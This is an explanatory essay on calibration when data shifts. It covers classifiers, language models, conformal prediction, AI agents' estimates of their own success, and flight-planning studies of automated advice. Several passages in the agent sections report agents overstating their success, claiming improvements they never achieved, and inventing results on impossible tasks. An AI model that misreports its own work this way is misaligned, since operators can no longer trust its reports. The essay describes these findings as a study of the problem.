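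Which category a change falls into depends on which variables the system represents. For a drone with an ice sensor, a harsh winter changes the mix of inputs. The drone would report 20% more often, and a log of its sensor readings would show why. For a drone without the sensor, the same winter invisibly changes the relation between input and outcome. An unmodeled factor is therefore a worse problem than an unusual value of a variable the system measures.

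Winter cold drains batteries as well as causing ice, so the charge readings might shift when ice forms, and an alert engineer could take that as a hint. The hint is unreliable, though, because ice can form without any change in the recorded charge.

### Image classifiers under shift

In the best-known test of calibration under shift, Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on distorted ones, with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at 5 strengths each. They compared an untreated network with temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, several approximate Bayesian methods, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to see how much its predictions vary.

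On slightly distorted pictures, the methods had similarly low calibration errors. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling, which had worked well on ordinary pictures, deteriorated much more than the ensembles. Most of an ensemble's benefit came from the first five networks.

The landing classifier's clear-air problem also occurs with real data. One test used advertising data, and the task was to predict clicks from 39 features of each ad display. To imitate the turnover of categories over time, the researchers replaced some categorical values with random ones. The temperature-scaled estimates then had a worse Brier score than the unscaled ones.

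The strong result for ensembles may not apply to unmodeled factors. Blur changes the image the networks receive, and ten networks can each react to it differently, which makes their average less confident. If no input records ice, the networks can't react to it, so its presence doesn't lower their confidence.

Even a visible change does not guarantee lower confidence. Ovadia and colleagues also tested classifiers of handwritten digits on pictures that contained no digits, and most methods still produced many high-confidence predictions.

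### Language models under shift

Temperature scaling on language models has the same weakness. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and general knowledge. All four had undergone preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people like and tends to make it overconfident. The researchers fitted the temperature on questions from the same collection as the test questions in the matched test, and on Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset, in the mismatched test. They also tested their own method, CALM, which adjusts the model's weights during training to make its predictions less concentrated. The figures are calibration errors in percentage points.

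| Model | No repair | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM with Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 25.1 | 10.5 |
| Vicuna | 5.8 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| Mistral | 33.5 | 5.6 | 27.4 | 8.2 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration for all four models when the temperature was fitted on similar questions. When it was fitted on Alpaca instead, two models ended up worse calibrated than without it, and only OLMo 2 kept nearly all the benefit. CALM held up better for three of the four, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy by 8 points, and the results for Llama-3.1 and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs.

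Other researchers train models to state their confidence in words or numbers. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. Each model estimated its probability of success before reasoning and again after answering. Training rewarded the first estimate for matching the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second for matching whether that answer was right. They then measured the second estimate's calibration on new maths problems and on three kinds of question absent from training.

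| Test questions | 7B before | 7B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar maths problems | 20.8 | 2.8 | 13.7 | 2.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 41.9 | 9.3 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 27.6 | 8.2 | 29.8 | 11.1 |
| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 72.0 | 29.6 | 88.7 | 39.9 |

The training helped everywhere, and the larger model was almost as well calibrated on science as on maths, so a shift doesn't always ruin calibration. But the smaller model's error was about three times as large on science and trivia as on maths, and ten times as large on the hard factual questions. Both models got only about 5% of those hard questions right. A model that is so rarely right can't be underconfident by much, so nearly all of the remaining 30 or 40 points of error must be overconfidence. The maths results also make the models look slightly better calibrated than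 they are, because the researchers used the same maths test to choose which version of each model to keep.

One of the comparison methods in this study illustrates the weakness of expected calibration error (ECE). With this method, the 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of only 2.3 points on maths. But its confidence was nearly the same for every answer, and a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one just 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

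Differences in difficulty can make it hard to tell how much of the extra error comes from the shift itself. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Networks are often best calibrated early in training, so its method saves an early copy and penalises the final model for departing too far from that copy's predictions. When Llama3-8B was trained this way on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, its calibration error on similar questions was 1.7 points, against 6.5 with ordinary training. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, the error was 9.3, against 18.3. Training on ARC-Challenge itself gave an error of 3.6 on those questions, so their difficulty explains only part of the 9.3. The error was 12.5 on a test of common sense and only 2.5 on another set of science questions.

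Correct answers for calibration are often scarce. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents BASC, a method that doesn't need them. BASC has a language model answer each calibration question at least twice and uses agreement between the answers as a rough stand-in for correctness. One version trains a small predictor to estimate agreement from the language model's internal state. A simpler version adjusts the probabilities that the language model gave to the words of its answer so that they match the observed rate of agreement.

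One study tested nine reasoning models, with calibration questions from either the same dataset as the test questions or a different one. The models' unadjusted word probabilities are a control, because they don't depend on the calibration questions. In both conditions, their error was about 10 points on maths and 29 on general questions, so the two conditions' test questions were about equally hard.

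| Method | Maths, same dataset | Maths, different dataset | General questions, same dataset | General questions, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted word probabilities | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| BASC, trained predictor | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 |
| BASC, adjusted word probabilities | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 |

For maths questions, changing the dataset removed nearly all the benefit of the trained predictor and made the adjusted probabilities worse than the unadjusted ones. For general questions, about half or more of the improvement remained. Zollo and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for how well their estimates match the rate of agreement, but they note that it no longer holds after a shift in the data.

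All of these models have at most 30 billion parameters, and the errors could be quite different for the much stronger models of late 2026. The tests are also easier than the case of the icy drone. A language model can tell trivia from arithmetic by reading the question, so in principle it could lower its confidence on an unfamiliar subject. But when the world changes and the question stays the same, nothing in the question signals the change. The day after an election, "Who is the prime minister?" may have a new answer, but a model without access to the news would be as confident as it was the day before.

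### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a range or set of possible answers, rather than a single accurate probability. The range or set should contain the truth with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The method can do this for almost any model, including a bad one.

Suppose the drone predicts how much of its battery a flight will use. The company sets aside 99 completed flights that it didn't use to build the model, and for each one it computes the error, meaning the difference between the predicted and the actual use. It sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. To get 90% coverage, it takes the error at position

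⌈0.90 × (99 + 1)⌉ = 90

where the brackets mean "round up". If the 90th smallest error is 6 percentage points of charge, every new prediction gets a range of plus or minus 6 points. A flight that should use 50% of the battery gets a range of 44% to 56%.

A classifier's error is usually one minus the probability it gave to the correct class. The company finds the threshold in the same way, and the prediction set for a new picture contains every class whose error would be at or below the threshold. The set might be "tarmac" for a clear picture and "tarmac or grass" for an unclear one.

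The guarantee is

P(truth lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the acceptable rate of misses, here 10%. It rests on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the 99 old flights and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. If so, the new flight's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the hundred errors. It has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than the threshold.

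The argument does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model has large errors and therefore gets wide ranges, but they still contain the truth 90% of the time. The model can also leave out ice, provided that ice is as common among new flights as it was among the 99. Hullman and colleagues point out that even the model's training data may come from somewhere else. Only the calibration cases and the new case have to be exchangeable.

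The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration flights and over new flights. People often misread it as the probability for a particular flight. The company's actual coverage will typically be within about 3 points of 90% with 99 calibration flights, and within about 0.3 points with 9,999. Coverage can also differ greatly between types of flight. If 2% of flights are icy and only 30% of those fall within their range, overall coverage of 90% means about 91% for ice-free flights.

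### When exchangeability fails

Suppose none of the 99 calibration flights met ice, and now 20% of flights do. Ice raises the power that the drone needs, so the battery use on icy flights often exceeds the range. If the range still contains the true value for 90% of ice-free flights but only 30% of icy ones, overall coverage is

0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 30% = 78%

If half the flights were icy, it would be 60%. More calibration data from ice-free flights wouldn't help. The ranges look the same as in autumn, and the drone still labels them "90%".

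The company can calculate a lower limit on coverage, but only if it knows about the ice. If it knows that no more than 20% of flights are icy, coverage can't fall below 0.80 × 90%, or 72%, even if the range is wrong on every icy flight.

Weighted conformal prediction restores coverage by weighting the calibration cases to match the current mix. Suppose 20% of the calibration flights were long, but 50% of current flights are. The company counts each long calibration flight 2.5 times (0.5 / 0.2) and each short one 0.625 times (0.5 / 0.8), then finds the threshold that covers 90% of the weighted total. This requires good estimates of both mixes and assumes that a flight of a given length uses as much battery as it did during calibration.

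Ice breaks that last assumption if the company has no record of it. The charges, distances and payloads are the same in both seasons, so every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't change. If the company did record ice and found it on 2% of its calibration flights, it could count each of those flights ten times to represent a winter with ice on 20% of flights. But that is only about two of the 99 calibration flights, far too few to show how batteries behave in ice. If none of the flights had ice, weighting couldn't correct for it.

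Some other variants guarantee coverage within groups that the designers name in advance, such as long and short flights, but they need more data. Icy flights could be one of these groups, though again only if the designers had thought of ice and could record it.

Online conformal prediction adjusts the range after each outcome, without requiring a theory about what has changed. For example, the company could widen the range by 0.9 points whenever the true battery use falls outside it and narrow it by 0.1 points whenever it falls inside. The two adjustments balance when one flight in ten is a miss, so coverage drifts towards 90%. When winter begins and coverage drops to 78%, the range starts to widen by an average of 0.22 × 0.9 − 0.78 × 0.1, or about 0.12 points per flight.

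That is slow, since adding even a few points takes dozens of flights, but larger steps would make the range jump around in ordinary weather. The method also needs each outcome soon after the prediction, which is easy for a battery and hard for a five-year medical forecast. The coverage it restores is still an average, so by midwinter the range may be wider than necessary for ice-free flights and too narrow for icy ones. The first icy flights of the season will have left with a range that suited autumn conditions.

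## How AI agents estimate their own chances of success

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and reading the result before choosing the next. Before handing over a long programming job, an operator might ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. If the job is to fix a bug, the agent starts with a short description and a large body of code it hasn't read. It may discover some of the factors that decide the outcome only halfway through the work, or never.

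### The information state

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity of interest as

P(agent succeeds on task | information state)

The information state is whatever the estimator has when it gives the figure. It may include the task description, the code, a record of the work so far or a finished patch (a set of changes to the code). These inputs correspond to the drone's battery charge, distance and payload, except that no designer fixed the list in advance. A file is an unmodeled factor until the agent opens it, even if it is in the next folder.

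Suppose an agent fixes 90% of bugs in code that has good tests and 30% of bugs in code that doesn't, and that half of all bugs are in each kind of code. An agent that has read only a bug's description should estimate a 60% chance of fixing it. Once it has looked for the tests, it should estimate 90% or 30%. Under Dawid's rule, forecasts based on more information average out to the forecast based on less, so reading more should spread the agent's estimates apart without changing their average, which should equal the true success rate at every stage.

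Giving agents more information about a task seems to improve their calibration. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, October 2026) tested Qwen3.5 agents on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. The agents received anything from the task alone to full instructions for doing it. Those with more information were better calibrated, and the added information improved results more than extra time or a larger model did.

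But in 42% of the set-ups, only some of the five identical runs finished. The runs in each set-up began with the same information, so no forecast made at the start could have distinguished those that finished from those that didn't.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

In their main experiment, published in February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run the tests.

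In the "before" condition, the estimator saw only the description and the original code. During the work, it saw the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch and was told either to judge whether the patch was correct or to look for bugs first. The table gives average estimates.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
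| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

The agents' average estimates fall during the work, then jump back up once there is a finished patch to review. Claude's average goes from 10 points below its actual success rate to 34 points above it. Sound estimates would average out to the actual success rate in every row.

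The estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the decline is not good evidence that the agents were noticing trouble. Throughout the work, the average estimates for successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other.

AUROC measures how well estimates separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing gives 0.5. The forecasts made before the work scored 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. The ordinary reviews scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, although the reviewers had more information. The forecasts scored higher for all three models, but with only 100 tasks, each difference could be due to chance.

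Confidence doesn't always fall as an agent works. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of programming problems. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. These agents judged their own work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the record. The models and tasks also differed, so it's hard to say what reversed the trend.

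Barkan and colleagues also showed that overconfidence can cost a model money. They offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that a model could do half of them. A contract with success probability p is worth 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a model that puts its chance at 70% expects to gain 40 cents from a contract that is worth nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing.

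### Two patches that failed

One task in the February 2026 study was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. The forecast made before the work gave a 45% chance of success. The biggest risk it listed was having to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on, without being able to look it up. The later review of the finished patch found that the "logic seems sound" and gave an 82% chance without mentioning that risk, but the patch failed.

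Kaddour and colleagues don't attribute the failure to the setting's name. But a patch with the wrong name can look as tidy as one with the right name, so tidiness is only weak evidence that the name is right. The 82% makes most sense as a conditional estimate of success, assuming the name is right. If a wrong name means certain failure, the earlier 45% then implies a 55% chance that the name is right, since 0.55 × 82% is about 45%.

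The other task was to make an identifier appear in the output of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch added the identifier to the fields that the software fetches. A reviewer with an ordinary prompt gave the patch an 85% chance of success because the new line matched the way the code handled similar identifiers. The reviewer with the bug-finding prompt traced the data further, to a function called get_doc that builds the output and omits the new field. It estimated a 25% chance, and this patch failed too.

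The function was in the code, and both reviewers could have opened it. The ice on the drone was a different kind of omission, because extra computing could not have found it in the drone's inputs. An agent can sometimes find what its estimate leaves out by reading more, and the bug-finding prompt gave it a reason to do so. Reviews with that prompt took about 23 steps instead of 13 and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

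Looking for bugs lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 points, much less than the drop from 85% to 25%, and still left them 20 to 40 points too high. In another example, an agent looking for bugs found only "minor concerns" and gave an 85% chance of success to a patch that failed.

### How much is bias and how much is missing information?

When most patches fail, lowering the estimates improves calibration even if the reviewer has found no bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the bug-finding prompt lowered the estimates for good patches and for bad ones.

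| Average drop in the estimate | Patches that worked | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The prompt just made all of GPT's estimates more pessimistic. It seems to have uncovered real faults for Gemini and Claude, but there were so few successes that those differences could still be due to chance.

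If GPT's estimates are simply too high, a formula should be able to fix them. Temperature scaling won't do, because on a yes-or-no forecast it can only pull the figure towards 50%, and GPT's success rate was 35%. Platt scaling also adds a constant:

log-odds of new estimate = a × (log-odds of old estimate) + b

where the log-odds of p is ln(p / (1 − p)). With a = 1 and b = −1.61, for example, 73% becomes 35% and 90% becomes 64%. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 42 points to 1, against 30 for the bug-finding prompt.

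Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they fitted a and b on the same 100 tasks they used to measure the remaining error. If they did, the error on new tasks would be larger than 1 point.

The result suggests that a uniform upward bias accounts for nearly all of GPT's calibration error, but omitted factors could still be the cause of that bias. If the agent never allows for hidden tests that check cases the description doesn't mention, every estimate will be too high, perhaps by similar amounts, and rescaling can subtract the average effect. The drone's 93.5% includes the average effect of ice in the same way, but it doesn't show which flights are icy.

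Rescaling with a positive *a* also leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so GPT's AUROC would still be a poor 0.58. Omissions specific to one task, as in the OpenLibrary case, would worsen the ranking. So would poor judgment of information the agent did use, and the study can't separate the two effects.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that always forecasting the actual success rate is calibrated but uninformative. For GPT, whose success rate was 35%, that forecast would have a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.23, where lower is better. The ordinary reviews scored 0.40 and the bug searches 0.31. A constant forecast also beats the other two models' forecasts from before and after the work. An operator who knew only a model's average success rate on such tasks would have made better predictions from that rate than from these self-assessments.

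*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports a test of rescaling on simpler programming problems. It used five-fold cross-validation, so each case's correction was fitted only on the other four fifths of the data. Rescaling brought the probabilities closer to the results but added little ability to predict them. In one set of results, the rescaled probabilities improved the Brier score by at most about 4% over always giving the average success rate.

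### Measurements on newer models

All three models in the February 2026 study now have successors. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) reports forecasts from one large open model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones, based only on the task description. The tasks involved command-line work, such as configuring systems and repairing code.

| Estimate minus actual success rate | TBLite (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 harder tasks) |
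|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

GLM-5.2's gap is less than half of what Kaddour and colleagues found, but the model succeeded on 62% to 73% of its tasks, which leaves less room for overconfidence. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Both had the same task description, so the results differed because the models differed in ability, and Qwen3.5-9B's estimate did not reflect its lower ability.

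Models do better on some other calibration tests. On the 200 questions in *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 6.9 points and GPT-5 had one of 6.7, compared with 5.3 for a human tester. Both models answered about three quarters of the questions correctly, so their better calibration may come partly from easier questions.

In the most recent results, from November 2026, agents judged whether their work was finished instead of estimating a probability of success. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, series of 20 programming requests that each built on the code from the previous ones. The agents submitted their work on each request when they judged it finished, and hidden tests showed that 66% to 84% of the requests were complete. Agents often relied on tests they had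 written themselves, but work that passed these tests was only slightly less likely to contain a mistake. This may be because an agent that misreads a request can build the same misreading into its tests.

Cuadron and Gupta also had each model review 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter but hardly better at telling good code from bad, and they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

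Outside information did help. Telling the agent once after a failed request that verification had failed, and giving it one chance to repair the work, raised from 51% to 59% the share of series that ended with all the code working.

Agents that do research can misjudge their results in much the same way. In one benchmark in *Open-Endedness Bench* (October 2026), rerunning the same experiment changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. The agents claimed improvements several times more often than they achieved them, and 60% of their follow-up experiments built on a gain that wasn't real.

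### Using the record of the whole run

Engineers can train a separate program to estimate an agent's chance of success from the record of its run, instead of asking the agent how confident it is. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes one such method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. The method condenses these probabilities into 48 numbers, which measure features such as how the probabilities vary within a step, how they change between steps and how long the run is. A simple statistical model, fitted on runs with known outcomes, uses these numbers to estimate the chance of success.

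The table compares the best version of the method with the agents' own stated confidence. The figures are from January 2026 and use cross-validation.

| Questions | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, from the run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, from the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 12.1 | 6.8 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 45.4 | 10.2 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
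| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 65.6 | 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On the hardest questions, calibration improved greatly but ranking barely improved, so the method seems mainly to have learned that the agents rarely succeed. The gains on the other two sets are more useful because the method also got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Long runs are often a sign of trouble, so a method for estimating an agent's chance of success may be detecting little more than run length. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, June 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. A score of one divided by the number of steps, which uses no confidence data, had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99. This score works well after a run but can't be calculated beforehand, because the number of steps isn't yet known.

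In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained the agent itself to state its confidence at every step, rewarding it for confidence that matched the final outcome. In results from October 2026, a small model's AUROC on recorded runs rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 across three environments. In two of the three, a predictor that used only the step number and output length did at least as well.

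To remove that effect, Hathidara compared attempts at the same task and looked at the first few steps separately. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. An operator needs that distinction to decide whether to stop a run.

### Internal signals and stated confidence

A model's internal activity can contain better information about its chances of success than the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as they answered questions. They recorded the models' activations, the lists of numbers a network computes while processing text, and looked for a direction in them that tracked accuracy. In one model, the position along that direction correlated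 at 0.80 with how often the model answered correctly.

Stated confidence followed a different direction from the first. The cosine of the angle between them was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response, a related comparison gave −0.63, so the two signals were partly opposed. Miao and Ungar adjusted the activations to make stated confidence match the internal signal more closely, which cut calibration error to between a quarter and a seventh of its original level.

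Those March 2026 results are for single questions, but there is some evidence that the same holds for agents. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success on multi-step programming and database tasks from the activations of three small models. In September 2026 they reported better results than with methods using only the generated text and its probabilities.

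Some overconfidence comes from information that the model has but doesn't include in its stated estimate. Reading the model's activations could correct that part, but it could not supply information the agent never had, such as the contents of a file it never opened.

### When the request leaves something out

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. An agent asked to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because many shirts look suitable, or because the user hasn't given a colour or size. A single confidence figure doesn't distinguish between these causes, although only the missing details call for a question. Matsnev therefore had agents report, at each step, both their confidence in the next action and a separate score for how incomplete the request was, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). If the incompleteness score was 0.5 or above, the agent had to ask the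 user.

Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two benchmarks and ran five models on them. Agents that reported two confidence numbers recognised incomplete requests better than agents that reported one, but GPT-5.1 still asked for clarification on only 48% of the incomplete household tasks and 11% of the incomplete shopping tasks. The extra reporting may also have interfered slightly with the agents' work, as average success across all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with the two numbers.

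An agent can recognise an obstacle and still handle it badly. In October 2026, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 tasks that couldn't properly be completed, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed (*Agentic Self-Awareness*). The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 cases, but it also stopped, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26.

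Chen and colleagues then searched for better instructions and control software, without changing the model. The success rate on this strict test rose from 45% to 94% for the tasks used in the search. A similar search on customer-service tasks did not improve results on new impossible tasks, and the agent solved 28% of new feasible tasks, down from 59%.

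## How operators use advice from an incomplete model

Designers know that their models leave things out, so they usually give the final decision to a person who can notice what is missing. In the early 2000s, for example, airline software calculated the most fuel-efficient route without accounting for the weather. A dispatcher, who shares responsibility for each flight with the captain, then checked that route against several separate weather sources and picked another if it passed through a storm.

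Engineers call software brittle if it works well in the situations its designers anticipated but fails in others. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder write that a system becomes brittle when something it doesn't model affects the solution. A human reviewer protects well against this, unless seeing the system's answer makes the reviewer less likely to think of the missing factor. Experiments on flight planning in the 1990s tested whether that happens.

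### A route between two storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots reroute simulated flights already in the air. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Their planning tool showed maps of the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and computed the time and fuel for any route.

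The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the tool. With the first, pilots sketched a route point by point, and the tool filled in details such as altitudes and fuel. With the second, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation, and the tool found the shortest route within them. The third had both functions and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the pilot opened the case, by default one with no predicted turbulence or precipitation.

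Every pilot replanned the same four flights in the same order. The third, from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, was designed to test brittleness. Thunderstorms were scattered across the route, and the tallest reached 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the aircraft's maximum altitude. The tool treated the forecast as certain. With the default limits, it proposed an eastern route between two large, severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged and closed the gap. A western route was better overall, though it had some moderate turbulence near the end.

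| Version of the tool | Chose the eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestion on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Suggestion shown at once | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The pilots who saw the computer's suggestion right away accepted the poor route most often, but they also explored the most alternatives, so they can't have been following it blindly.

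### Why pilots accepted the eastern route

Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Several pilots in the third group saw the eastern route, generated a western one, and checked the western one for turbulence. They found moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight and rejected the western route for that reason alone. They then accepted the eastern route and showed no sign of having considered that the storms beside it might not behave as forecast.

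One of these pilots had compared the eastern route's time and fuel with the original plan's before looking at any weather. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route.

Elimination by aspects means rejecting an option on a single criterion without comparing the options as a whole. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route did this too. He picked one leg at a time to avoid the nearest storm and never compared the whole route with a western one. He also preferred the western route in the debriefing.

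The tool's turbulence display was a poor way to check the route it suggested. The tool had searched the forecast for a route without turbulence, so checking that route against the same forecast was bound to show none. A pilot had to remember that forecasts can be wrong to see the danger.

The search also favoured routes close to storms, because it looked for the shortest acceptable route, and the shortest way around an obstacle runs along its edge. Suppose a storm's edge is equally likely to end up further in or further out than forecast, with a standard deviation of 20 miles (an invented figure). A route along the forecast edge has a 50% chance of being inside the storm. The chance falls to 16% for a route 20 miles further out, and to 2% for one 40 miles further out. If the tool treats the forecast as exact, it counts all three routes as clear of the storm and picks the first because it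 is the shortest.

Something similar happened on the first of the four flights, from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north around a line of thunderstorms. The tool's northern route turned back towards the destination close to the forecast storm. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with a search function chose that route, but only two of the sketchers did, and six stayed further north. Chance alone would produce differences this large between the groups less than 0.4% of the time.

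Layton and colleagues trace the difference to what the pilots had to look at. Sketchers had to zoom in on the map to choose the next point on the route. At that scale they could easily see how close the shorter leg came to the storm, and some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north. Most of the others viewed the finished route on a map of the whole country and concluded it looked fine.

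Both routes were reasonable, so nobody made a mistake on this flight. But the result is the study's best evidence that a tool's design can affect whether people think about uncertainty the tool leaves out. The researchers hadn't predicted it, and they admit that, like the pilots who saw a suggestion, they hadn't thought enough about errors in the forecast.

### How much the numbers can support

The difference on the Texas flight is much less certain. Of the 20 pilots in the first and third groups, 5 chose the eastern route. If the version of the tool made no difference, those 5 could have been any of the 20 with equal probability. Fisher's exact test uses this to calculate the chance that at most one of them was a sketcher:

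[C(10,0) × C(10,5) + C(10,1) × C(10,4)] / C(20,5) = (252 + 2,100) / 15,504 = 0.15

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in ten (two-sided p = 0.30). Combining the two groups whose tool could suggest routes gives 7 of 20 against 1 of 10 (two-sided p = 0.21).

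If the true rates were 10% and 40%, the difference would be very important for safety, but researchers would need more than 30 pilots per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, another report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one.

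The sketchers also made mistakes that a suggestion could have prevented. On the Texas flight, one flew east around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have. On the second flight, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three of the sketchers hadn't looked at the winds. The tool's model included wind, and 19 of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion went north. On the fourth flight, the three groups made fairly similar choices.

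The tool gave no confidence estimate, so the experiment is evidence about advice that leaves out uncertainty and can't establish how pilots would have read an estimate. One from the same model might not have helped much, because a program that treats the forecast as certain would give the eastern route a 100% chance of avoiding the storms.

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) describe an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) cover 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, and conclude that showing people a suggestion early in their own evaluation can significantly affect how they assess the situation and compare the alternatives. The dispatchers are a useful addition because their job includes checking routes against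 the weather. But the 30 pilots appear to be the same ones as before, so the 1997 paper isn't an independent test of pilots.

### Status displays and command displays

An aid can have a status display, which describes the situation (for example, ice on the wings), or a command display, which shows the operator what to do (for example, that a pilot should lower the nose).

Another simulator experiment compared status and command displays. Of the 27 pilots, nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in icing conditions, and some of those conditions were unfamiliar to the pilots. The aid was right on some approaches and wrong on others.

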